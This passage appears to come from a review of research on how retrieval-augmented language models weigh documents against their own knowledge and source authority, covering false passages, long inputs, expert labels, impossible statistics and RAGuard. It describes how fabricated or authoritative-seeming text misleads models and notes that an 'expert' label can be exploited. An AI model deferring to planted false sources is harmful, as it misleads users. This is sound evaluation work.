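Jeripity Venkata argues that these studies seem to conflict only because they concern three different situations. In the first, the model sees a single document and nothing prompts it to use its own knowledge, so its answer depends on how coherent the document is. In the second, the model draws on both the document and its own knowledge, and its answer depends on how well it has learned the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to prefer, and the model mostly follows that instruction.

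The claim about the first situation rests on a comparison of earlier studies, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that he did not vary coherence himself. He compares a 47% rate of keeping the old answer, which he attributes to Longpre and colleagues, with a 96% rate of adopting the new one in Xie and colleagues' work, and describes the gap as 49 points. But these rates measure different things. If 47% of answers stayed the same, at most 53% can have followed the document, so the gap would be at least 43 points. A single figure also cannot represent the 2021 results, in which the memorisation ratio ranged from 1.5% to more than 50% depending on the questions and the size of the model. The two teams also used very different systems, one trained for the task and the other prompted in plain language.

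He lists a second disagreement, between studies with one source and studies with several. His reference for one side has the identifier of Xie and colleagues' own paper, which reports both findings and already explains them by the difference in set-up.

His own results suggest that persuasive writing isn't needed to make a model adopt a false answer. The document in his first condition was one bare sentence, such as a statement that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, and four of the five models adopted the false answer at least 94% of the time at every level of popularity. The sentence also contained no clues to the original answer, which fits the idea that models resist swapped passages because such clues remain in them. Testing this would require comparing swapped passages with and without the clues, on the same questions and models.

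The evidence on the second situation is mixed. When the model's own answer was already in the conversation, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer on 85% of questions about obscure subjects and 54% of those about popular ones. The rate also fell from obscure to popular subjects for DeepSeek V3, from 64% to 43%, but only from 96.0% to 94.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The message that introduced the false sentence also announced that a new source disagreed. It is unclear whether the models were drawing on firmer knowledge, keeping to their earlier answers or reacting to the announcement. This condition is also quite unlike Xie and colleagues' experiment, in which a second passage supported the model's memory.

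The boundary between the situations is also unclear. In another condition, a single message repeated the model's earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer 98% of the time, regardless of the subject's popularity. Jeripity Venkata concludes that such prompts may belong to the first situation after all. Llama was more resistant on popular subjects even with a single document, where the account predicts no such effect. He attributes some of that resistance to absurd false answers, such as an Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul. If the results decide which situation a prompt belongs to, the account can fit almost any result. It is more useful as a reminder to compare results from similar prompts than as a way to predict what a model will do.

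The effect of the instructions has much better support, because he changed only the instructions and kept the questions and false sentences the same.

### When the task calls for the text or for memory

Sun and colleagues mainly studied the role of the task. They started from questions with more than one defensible answer, such as what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributed the grooves to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a passage crediting the gravity of Mars was a plausible contradiction, and one about a witch's dance party was an implausible one. They then used each passage in several tasks: copying out the relevant sentence, answering from the passage alone, answering from memory alone, and presenting both views.

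The same contradictory passage helps in one task and harms in another, partly because different answers count as correct in each task. But other models, like GPT-5.2, also switched only partly between the passage and their memory. All six models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, did worse with contradictory passages, whether they had to answer from the passage or from memory. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

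In the copying task, the models found the relevant sentence almost as well when it contradicted their prior knowledge as when it didn't. The pattern in the other tasks also held when the researchers looked only at passages from which a model had copied correctly. Failure to find the evidence therefore can't fully explain the errors, and at least some must have come from how the models used the evidence after finding it.

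Models followed a passage more when it came with an explanation of why it contradicted their view. This helped on tasks that required answering from the passage and hurt on tasks that required answering from memory. Repeating the passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation helped at least as much on the first kind of task and did less harm on the second. A developer who sees a model respond to a reasoned argument should therefore check whether repetition alone would have had the same effect.

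Sun and colleagues also found that language models can misgrade answers. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In one example, the question was whether a toothache can be treated without a dentist, and the passage, which contained dangerous advice about sandpaper and motor oil, supported the answer "yes". The task was to answer from the text, and the tested model repeated the passage faithfully, but GPT-4o marked its answer wrong because the advice was harmful. Grading errors like this can make it look as if a model ignored evidence that it actually used.

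### Longer inputs

Retrieval systems often supply far more text than the answer requires. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, report that models rely more on memory as the input grows. They tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on 300 questions each, keeping only subjects on which the model gave a consistent answer. They then gave the model a passage that either agreed or conflicted with that answer, surrounded by increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The models did better with the agreeing passage, and the gap grew with input length, reaching as much as 10 points for Llama.

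In the published example of a conflicting passage, the model has learned that Wang Nan is a table tennis player, and the passage is about a speed skater of the same name. Both facts are true, and the question asks for Wang Nan's occupation without specifying which person it means. A model that answers "table tennis player" may be ignoring the passage, or it may be interpreting the question reasonably.

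A simpler possible explanation for the growing gap is that models miss the passage more often in longer inputs, not that they increasingly prefer memory. Suppose a model finds the passage 95% of the time in a short input and 85% of the time in a long one, and answers from memory whenever it doesn't find it. Its score stays at 100% when the passage agrees with its memory, since both give the same answer, but falls from 95% to 85% when they conflict. The gap grows by 10 points even though the model follows every passage it finds. However, when Fu and colleagues inserted a made-up fact into long essays and asked for it directly, the same two models retrieved it at least 98% of the time. This counts against the explanation that models simply fail to find the passage, though an invented fact among essays may stand out more than a short biography does.

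A related test required the model to combine its memory with the text it was given. For example, to name the favourite thing of a certain book's author, the model had to recall who wrote the book and then find the fact about that person in the input. Llama-3.1 70B scored 96% when the input contained one such fact and about 75% when it also contained facts about three other people. A score based only on final answers would not show whether the model got a question wrong because it had forgotten the author, missed the fact or failed to connect the two.

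Some of the apparent failures came from the limit on answer length. With a single inserted fact, Qwen2.5 72B scored 64% when answers were limited to 32 tokens and 94% when they were limited to 64. The longer limit helped because the model's answers tended to begin with a statement that the text didn't contain the information, and then give it.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested the effect of input length with synthetic questions that models almost never answered correctly without the text, so they could rarely rely on memory. The share of the available benefit that Qwen2.5-14B obtained from the input, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.999 with about 4,000 tokens to 0.599 with 8,000, 0.301 with 16,000 and 0.163 with 32,000. Taken at face value, these results show that length alone can make a model fail to use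 evidence.

But the software may have cut off the beginning of the longer inputs. Multiplying each of the last three scores by the length of the input gives between 4,800 and 5,200 tokens, and the same is true of Qwen3-14B. With the longest inputs, both models scored 1.000 when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text, about half that when it was in the tenth before, and close to zero when it was anywhere earlier. These results would be expected if the software had passed on only about the last 5,000 tokens. Xia set the limit at 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented this, so the models may instead have strongly favored the end of the text. Counting the tokens that each model processed would settle the question. If the software did cut the input, the low scores don't show that the models neglected the evidence, because they never received it.

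### Splitting a question into parts

Several teams have tried to assign each failure to a stage of the process. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) divided 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into sub-questions, called facets, and used a search program to find five passages for each. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3 8B then answered in three modes: from the passages alone, with the option to reply that there was no answer; from the passages and general knowledge; and from memory. The combination of results across the three modes determined the label.

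| Label | Rule | Medicine | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Search finds nothing relevant, and the passages-only mode gives no answer | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Misalignment | The passages are on the topic but contradict or do not support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Overridden | Search finds relevant passages and the passages-only mode fails, but one of the other modes succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
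| Helpful | Memory fails, but the passages-only mode succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Robust | All three modes succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Elchafei and colleagues interpret the third row as cases where models ignored the evidence in favour of memory, and they conclude that this is a much bigger problem than search. The rule doesn't support that reading, because it can label good behaviour "overridden". If a passage is on the right topic but lacks the answer, a careful model will decline to answer from it and may then answer correctly from memory.

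Their own worked example is such a case, because it is hard to see what evidence the model ignored. The question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American college football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. For both sub-questions, the model gave no answer in the passages-only mode and correctly named Billy Vessels in the other two modes. The passages closely resembled the sub-questions, with similarity scores of 0.82 and 0.77. But the best support scores were 0.00 and 0.10, on a scale where 1 means a passage fully supports the answer. The explanation of the second label even describes the retrieved evidence as insufficient.

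The rule can also get the cause of an error backwards. Another example is a question about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. GPT-4o mini correctly answered Serb from memory, gave no answer from the passages alone, and answered Bosnian when it could use both. The rule as written would count this as memory overriding the evidence because one of the other modes succeeded, but adding the passages seems to have displaced a correct memory.

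The first row doesn't measure search either. All three models worked with the same medical sub-questions and the same search program, so search should have failed equally often for each. But the share labelled as failure was 20.6% for Gemini, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama, so the label evidently depends on how a model responds to the passages.

The 28.4% figure therefore measures how often a pattern of answers occurs, and it has no clear relation to how often models neglect evidence. Estimating that rate would require checking which passages contain the answer and counting failures only among those.

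### Four matched conditions

Xia's main experiment comes closer to the clean test described above. Each model answers the same questions with no evidence, with the full set of passages, with a few chunks chosen by a search program, and with only the passages that people had marked as supporting the answer. Xia then calculates what share of the possible benefit survives in a realistic input:

share recovered = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

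Here S₀ is the score with no evidence, S₁ the score with only the supporting passages, and S the score in the condition under study. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Qwen2.5-14B had typical scores on two sets of questions that require facts from several articles.

| Question set | No evidence | Full set of passages | Retrieved chunks | Supporting passages only |
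|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.186 | 0.549 | 0.378 | 0.774 |

On HotpotQA, the model recovered 94% (0.492/0.526) of the benefit from the full set of passages and 66% from the retrieved chunks. (Xia averages over groups of similar questions and gets 91% and 64%.) Most of the remaining error persists when the model sees only the supporting passages, so the difficulty lies in the reasoning, the wording of the answer or the reference answers. The GII calculated from the same scores would be 0.35, which would wrongly suggest considerable neglect. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model recovered only 62% from the full set, which is better evidence of neglect, or at least of distraction by the other passages.

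With this design, Xia can also identify redundant documents. In nine of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-14B did no better with the supporting passages than from memory. Xia leaves such groups out of the ratio because there is no benefit to recover. The score with supporting passages is also not a strict upper limit. On the synthetic questions, the same model scored 0.903 with only those passages and 0.975 with retrieved chunks, perhaps because the chunks included useful surrounding text.

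Xia changes the evidence and keeps the model, questions and scoring the same, so any difference in scores beyond chance must come from the change in evidence. The comparison doesn't show which step inside the model went wrong, and Xia doesn't claim that it does.

A separate set of automatic labels is meant to identify that step. The four kinds of failure are locating (the model misses the relevant passages), selecting (it picks distracting passages or only some of the necessary ones), integrating (it doesn't combine them properly) and converting (it identifies the right passages but gives the wrong answer). For Qwen2.5-14B on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the full set of passages, the shares were 10.4% for locating, 3.6% for selecting, 27.2% for integrating and 12.4% for converting. With retrieved chunks, the share for locating rose to 44.0%.

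Xia attributes that rise to lost evidence. The model probably has little to do with it, since it can't locate a passage that the search program has left out. The same label therefore suggests a model failure in one condition and a search failure in the other.

The labels are even weaker evidence about individual answers. The model returns only an answer and a list of the passages it cites, so any labelling rule must infer the intermediate steps from these. A model can cite the right passages but answer from memory, or use a passage that it doesn't cite. When people labelled a sample of the failures, they agreed with each other moderately well, but the automatic rule's labels agreed much less with their final labels. Xia therefore uses the labels only to describe broad patterns.

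### Removing a passage or exchanging a component

Removing a passage and asking the question again gives more direct evidence of whether it affected the answer. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam count a passage as contributing if the answer changes more often when they remove it than when they rerun the same input.

An answer that stays the same does not show that the model neglected the passage. The model may have already known the answer, or another passage may have contained the same fact, as in some of Jain and Vedam's own cases.

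Removing a passage is also better for detecting that a model used it than that the model ignored it. If the answer is wrong both with and without the passage, the model may have ignored the passage, or it may have read it and failed at the next step. Giving the model only the supporting passages would help separate these cases, because a model that still fails probably has a reasoning problem. Replacing a passage tests whether the new text leads the model to a different answer, and it needs plain removal as a control.

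*Legal RAG Bench*, a benchmark for systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents, applies a similar idea to whole components. In its factorial design, researchers pair every search program with every language model and compare all the combinations. This made-up example, with two of each, shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Search program 1 | 50 | 60 |
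| Search program 2 | 70 | 90 |

Switching the search program adds 25 points on average, and switching the model adds 15. These are causal effects because the researcher chose the combinations and kept everything else the same. The better search program helps model B more than model A (30 points against 20), possibly because model B makes better use of the extra evidence. Testing each component separately would not reveal this difference.

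The averages depend on which components the researcher included, so they don't show that search causes more of the errors. With two excellent search programs and one poor model, the same design would make the model look like the main problem. The effects also describe whole sets of questions, so to explain one wrong answer, a researcher still has to check whether the right passage was in the input. If it was, the factorial comparison can't show whether the model ignored the passage or reasoned poorly from it. Adding a third "search program" that always returns exactly the supporting passages would bring the design close to Xia's and show how much error remains when the search is perfect.

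## Experiments that vary the authority of the source

Most of the experiments so far kept the signs of a source's reliability constant, so they could show that a false document changed an answer, but not whether the document's apparent authority contributed to the change. To test that, an experimenter keeps the question and the claim fixed and varies who appears to make the claim, how reliable that source is supposed to be, or how rigorous the claim looks.

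*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), an early example from RAG, labelled retrieved documents as written by a human or a machine. Models were more likely to cite documents labelled as human-written, even when a language model had written them.

It can be reasonable for a model to accept a claim more often when the claim is labeled as coming from a more authoritative source. Someone who knows nothing else about a drug should believe a pharmacist over a stranger. To call a model's deference excessive, we need some idea of how much deference the label deserves.

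### The same wrong answer from different sources

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They then repeated each question with one added sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option X." They varied the source named in the sentence, but for any given question X was always the same wrong option. Their main measure is the share of initially correct answers that switched to X. This is similar to the misleading rate, except that the model sees a single added sentence instead of a document.

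Across the four models, answers followed the sentence on 41.1% of questions when it named an expert and 12.5% when it named most people who saw the question. Gemma-4-31B followed the expert on 66.0% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B each on 37.0%, and GPT-5.4 on 17.0%. Qwen followed a student who "guessed" X almost as often as the expert (34.7%), while Claude followed the student only 5.4% of the time.

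Some of these switches may be noise. The models got only about half the questions right without a hint, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. Ravikiran and Vohra also tested an irrelevant sentence of similar length, but they did not report how often it made a model switch to X. Noise is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 29 points between the expert and the majority, but it could explain the smallest rates, such as Claude's 1.3% for "another AI assistant".

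Whether models should follow the expert depends on how often experts are right. Accuracy was 49.9% with the irrelevant sentence, 84.9% when the expert named the right option and 30.0% when the expert named a wrong one. A correct expert therefore raised accuracy by 35 points and a mistaken one lowered it by 20, so including the expert's answer would raise accuracy overall if experts were right more than about 36% of the time. This assumes that mistaken experts choose wrong options at random, as in the test, whereas real experts probably make more tempting mistakes. Real experts should be right more often than 36% of the time. The 41.1% figure is evidence that a liar can exploit the word "expert", but it doesn't show that models should ignore the word.

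*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that the same false claim swayed models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. The effect is therefore not simply a tendency to please the user.

### How much deference is reasonable

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives an exact answer when a source's reliability is known. Suppose a model on its own gives option D on a four-option question a probability of 40%. An independent predictor, which is right 75% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, also picks D.

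If D is right, the chance that the predictor picks it is 75%. If another option is right, the chance is a third of the remaining 25%, or about 8.3%. The prediction is therefore nine times as likely if D is right. The odds on D rise from 40:60 to 360:60, which is a probability of 86%. For a predictor with accuracy r,

new odds = old odds × 3r/(1 − r)

At r = 25%, the predictor does no better than chance, so the factor is 1 and the model should ignore the prediction. Below 25%, the predictor's choice of D is evidence against D.

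*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) puts this description of the predictor into prompts and varies the stated accuracy, r, from 0% to 100%. It tests two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on 200 questions each, sampling every question at least 200 times to estimate how the probability of the named option changes. It reports this change as a shift in log-odds, for which Bayes' rule prescribes log(3r/(1 − r)). The table applies the paper's average shifts to an option that starts at a probability of 40%.

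| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 75% | 89% |
| 25% | 40% | 77% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% | 77% | 92% |
| 75% | 86% | 78% | 95% |
| 95% | 97% | 82% | 97% |

When the hint came from a professor, a friend or a dog, the average shift was nearly the same for starting probabilities anywhere between 10% and 90%. Individual questions varied a good deal, so using one average shift is a simplification.

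When the predictor is at chance, the whole rise from 40% to 77% or 91% is over-trust. When it is right 75% of the time, most of Qwen's rise is reasonable, and only the last 9 points are excessive. Gemma defers too little to predictors that are right 75% or 95% of the time. It barely responds to the stated accuracy, which is a bigger problem than its over-trust. A test with only misleading hints would miss this, because every switch would count as a failure.

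The models' clearest error involved a predictor with a stated accuracy of 0%. Any option it picked had to be wrong, yet both models became more likely to choose that option. They could move away from an option, and did when the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* X. But they became slightly more likely to choose X when the prompt attributed it to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". In some of the published reasoning samples, the models treated that suggestion as an instruction, so part of the effect may come from misunderstanding the task rather than believing the source.

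Guo and colleagues also tested a setup closer to RAG, in which they placed hints from a professor or a dog inside a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer website. Outside the excerpt, they added a warning that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. The warning weakened the effect, but the hint still multiplied the odds on the named option by about 3 to 8, depending on the model and the source, which is more weight than any reasonable reading of the warning allows.

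These two models have only about 2 billion parameters. Ravikiran and Vohra tested larger ones with a simpler label, describing the source as one that "is correct N% of the time". The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that switched to the wrong option.

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
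| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

By Bayes' rule, a model should switch to the source's answer when the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. This assumes that the model's remaining probability is spread evenly over the other options and the source's errors evenly over the wrong ones. The number of options then makes no difference. A model should therefore rarely give up a well-supported answer for a source that is right 20% of the time, but often for one that is right 90% of the time.

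Gemma comes closest to this pattern, although a test that used only the 90% label would make it look like the most easily misled of the four. Qwen switched about as often at every level, so it probably followed the 20% source too often. GPT-5.4 looks the most robust, but it answered only 46% of the questions correctly without a cue, and a model with that accuracy may do better by following a source that is right 90% of the time. Ravikiran and Vohra warn that their results do not establish over-deference, because they did not measure how confident each model was in its first answer. The models also could not check whether the stated reliability was true.

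### Impossible statistics

Real documents seldom state how often their source has been right, so readers look for other signs of quality, such as a description of how the author reached a figure. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models on workplace chat threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay. A senior partner, a bank and a customer estimate 80% to 85%, while an analyst estimates 49%.

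Only the analyst's message changed between versions. In the plainest version, the analyst gives just the number. Another version adds a suitable method, based on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts. A third adds plausible statistics, and a fourth adds an impossible 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) of 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the interval should be about four percentage points wide, and one this narrow would require around ten million accounts.

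When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the flaw in at least 95% of its reviews. The two other scenarios were harder. Five models usually noticed an implausibly high correlation in the public health scenario, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. In the marketing scenario, no model identified an impossibly small p-value more than 23% of the time. The review prompt also led all six models to criticise every valid claim, so only how often they named the specific flaw is informative.

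In the threads, even impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence. The researchers measured influence by where a model's estimate fell between the other sources' average (0) and the analyst's figure (1). When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the method gave the analyst more influence than the method alone, and adding impossible ones produced about 74% of that increase.

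A precise number might pull an estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring, even if it doesn't make its source seem more credible. To control for this, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model chose the analyst, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Model | Number only | Method, no statistics | Method, valid statistics | Method, impossible statistics |
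|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 74 | 93 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 92 | 98 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 97 | 99 | 84 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7 | 62 | 78 | 76 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 97 | 100 | 98 |

Anchoring can't explain these choices, because the answer is a name. But most of the analyst's credibility came from the description of the method. Adding impossible statistics to that description clearly raised the analyst's credibility only with Haiku and Qwen, and lowered it by 13 points with Opus. It is also reasonable to prefer a source that explains its method to three that give only numbers, even if one of its statistics is wrong. Describing an unsuitable method added little credibility with five of the six models, so technical language alone was not enough for them.

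Averaging over the scenarios also hides a difference that matters for the paper's main claim, that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. The customer scenario is the only one in which every model reliably identified the flaw. There, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost exactly the same share of influence when the statistics were impossible as when there were none, and a larger share when they were valid. These models seem to have given the analyst no credit for the impossible interval, but no penalty either. In the other two scenarios, every model gave the analyst at least as much influence with impossible statistics as with valid ones, but in the marketing scenario the models rarely recognised the flaw.

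A checklist of the relevant statistical checks helped some models. With it, Opus's reliance on the analyst fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. GPT-5.4's reliance fell from 0.48 to 0.26 and from 0.58 to 0.54, respectively. Pradhan and Goley call the overall result blanket scepticism, but Opus and GPT-5.4 became considerably more selective. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo did not. The checklist is also unrealistic, because its author must know what kind of fault to expect.

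Signs of seniority had almost no effect. The senior person's mention of an upcoming meeting with the other partners made no measurable difference. The word "expert" had a strong effect in the multiple-choice test, but there the model was given only a label, with no argument or method. The seniority cue was also mild, and it belonged to a different source from the one whose influence the researchers measured.

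### A claim from the World Health Organization

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, used stronger institutional labels. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, and each wrote a claim contradicting its own position. The researchers then attributed this counter-claim to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and combined each source with one of four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

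Four of the claims were plainly false, for example that 5G signals sever bonds in human DNA. The paper's headline finding is that models were nearly immune to persuasion on these claims. Yet when the counter-claim came from the WHO, their average ratings moved one to two points towards the falsehood. Both statements can be true because of how the main index works:

trust elasticity = d × (s₁ − s₀)/(a × e)

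Here s₀ and s₁ are the ratings before and after, d is +1 or −1 so that movement towards the counter-claim is positive, and a and e are the levels of authority and evidence, from 1 to 4. A two-point move towards the counter-claim counts as 2 after a Reddit post about a pilot study, but only 0.125 after a WHO statement about a large trial. Because the index divides by authority, it is a poor guide to whether authority matters.

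Another four claims were broadly defensible but stated without qualification, such as that walking 10,000 steps a day brings no benefit beyond 7,500. The paper's appendix describes a backfire effect, in which more prestigious sources made models hold on to their original view. This seems to get the direction of the change wrong. The models mostly agreed with these claims at first, so a lower rating meant that they had moved towards the counter-claim. When Llama-3.3 70B's average rating fell by three points after a WHO statement, the statement had persuaded it. The main text corrects for direction and finds "no consistent backfire". More prestigious sources therefore appear to have been more persuasive on both kinds of claim.

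It is harder to judge how much of this is over-trust. A real WHO statement backed by a trial of 8,200 people would be a good reason to reconsider almost anything, but a model that knows the WHO's actual position on vaccines should doubt that the WHO blamed them for autism. With a forged or altered document, the important question is often whether the named institution wrote it, and the experiment did not include that question.

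### An official record against the documents

In the studies above, the models could check a false claim only against their own knowledge or other people's assertions. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, supplied documents that could expose the false claim. They tested judges, language models that check another system's answers before a user sees them. Each answer cited an RFC, one of the numbered technical documents that define internet standards, as the current specification for some topic. The judge had to decide whether a newer RFC had replaced it.

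The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, without the sentences that announced the replacement. In some conditions, it also received a line from an amendment record. The researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught without the record and with it presented in different ways.

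| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the authoritative record than with no record, and a second random choice of deletions gave the same result. In the third column, the record's statement "no replacement recorded" was true but incomplete, and it still stopped judges from reporting what they could infer from the documents.

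Without the official record, the judges had to infer from the similarity of two abstracts that one RFC had replaced the other, and they objected to 6 to 9 of 48 RFCs that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced. The complete record let them catch nearly every outdated citation and avoid most of these false alarms. A judge with no reason to suspect gaps in an official record should therefore probably prefer it to its own inference.

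The warning supplies such a reason. With the warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught nearly as many errors as they had without the record. Claude caught just as many, although its recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The three models' false alarms also returned to roughly the earlier level, so they seem to have switched from one source to the other instead of weighing both. Gemma still missed 19 of the 24 errors after the warning, 8 more than with no record, which makes it the most likely case of over-trust in this experiment.

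Two of the deleted replacements provide a more direct test because the newer document's title shows that the old one is obsolete, which is explicit evidence rather than just a resemblance. One is titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". Gemini caught both replacements from the documents alone but missed both when the record listed the old RFC as in force.

### From labels to altered documents

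An altered regulation usually has no separate label for an experimenter to change. Its authority comes from its title, numbering and legal phrasing, which Molfetta and colleagues kept in their altered EU acts. Their CSI compares error rates with original and altered acts. Because both look official, the comparison can't show whether the official appearance contributed to the errors. The models might have chosen the foil just as often if the same false clauses had appeared in a student's notes.

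The label experiments make it plausible that appearance contributes, but their effect sizes don't transfer to documents such as regulations. A model that reads "a subject expert chose option X" has only the label to go on, while a regulation also contains clauses and dates it can reason from. In *AuthorityBench* (2026), five models rated the authority of websites less accurately when the researchers added text from the pages, which suggests that models may judge authority less well when they have more to read. Other features can also outweigh a credible name. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), repeating the less credible of two conflicting sources reversed the models' preference.

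Cues inside the text can also matter. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) describes an earlier test, FalseCite, in which three models made more errors when false claims came with fabricated citations. The impossible confidence interval more closely resembles an altered document, because the claim and the method stay the same and the only sign of an error is a detail that a careful reader could check.

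Bayes' rule also implies that a model can follow an altered document without over-trusting it. Suppose one in a thousand acts in a legal collection contains an alteration that changes the answer. A model that is 95% sure of its own answer should still follow an act that contradicts it, unless something in the act looks wrong. It will occasionally replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but a model that always kept its own answer would be wrong far more often. The evidence of over-trust is much stronger if the model follows the act despite a credible warning, a contradictory document or a detail in the act that cannot be true.

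None of the five main experiments in this section separated the effect of authority from the effect of false content, which would require varying both. Researchers could present the original and altered versions of each regulation in two forms, as an official act and as unsigned notes with the same clauses. If models chose the foil more often when the altered version looked official, the official appearance would be part of the cause. Comparing the two forms of the original would show how much correct evidence models ignore when it looks less official.

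## Misleading and outdated documents that occur in the world

Experimenters wrote nearly all the false documents described so far, or had language models write them. Such a document typically contradicts one known fact directly, and it is often the only passage in the input relevant to the question. Misleading text found outside experiments may contain no false sentences. It can leave out a qualification, present an opinion as a finding, or apply an old figure to a new situation. Readers also usually encounter it alongside other pages, some of which contradict it.

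These differences could make an artificial test too hard or too easy. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out that one dataset's change to the worldwide takings of the film *Titanic*, from 2.187 billion to another number, would probably mislead people too. Some of the altered EU acts contain similar changes, with nothing to warn a model that the number is wrong. A slanted post on a web forum often contains warning signs that give a careful reader a better chance, but it is rarely as blatant as the statement that London is the capital of Poland.

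### Political claims and Reddit posts

Zeng and colleagues built RAGuard, a benchmark of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated the claims on a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to true and false, leaving out intermediate ratings. About half the claims are true. For each claim, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate search terms and Google to collect up to ten posts from the discussion site Reddit, for a total of 16,331 documents.

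GPT-4 judged each claim using one post at a time as its only context. A post counted as supporting if GPT-4's verdict matched PolitiFact's, misleading if the verdict was the opposite, and unrelated if GPT-4 found the post irrelevant. This method labeled 16% of the posts supporting, 11% misleading and 72% unrelated.

Eight models then judged the claims with no documents, with the top one or five posts from a search program, and with only misleading posts. The prompts warned that the context might be unrelated or wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

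| Model | No documents | One post found by search | Five posts found by search | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
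| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

Every model did worse with retrieval than without it. With ordinary search, the losses averaged only 3.4 points with one post and 4.6 with five, and o4-mini's losses of less than a point could be due to chance. The search program could also return only Reddit posts, not official statistics or PolitiFact's own article. The result is a good reason not to check political claims on Reddit, but it is much weaker evidence about retrieval from better collections.

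Misleading posts alone lowered average accuracy from 65% to 36%, but part of that fall comes from how the researchers chose the posts. They compared GPT-4's verdict with the post to PolitiFact's verdict, not to GPT-4's verdict without the post. A post could therefore count as misleading even if GPT-4 would have misjudged the claim without it. The closed-book scores in the table cover all the claims, but only 788 claims have a misleading post, and these are probably harder than average. Closed-book accuracy on the same 788 claims would be a fairer baseline.

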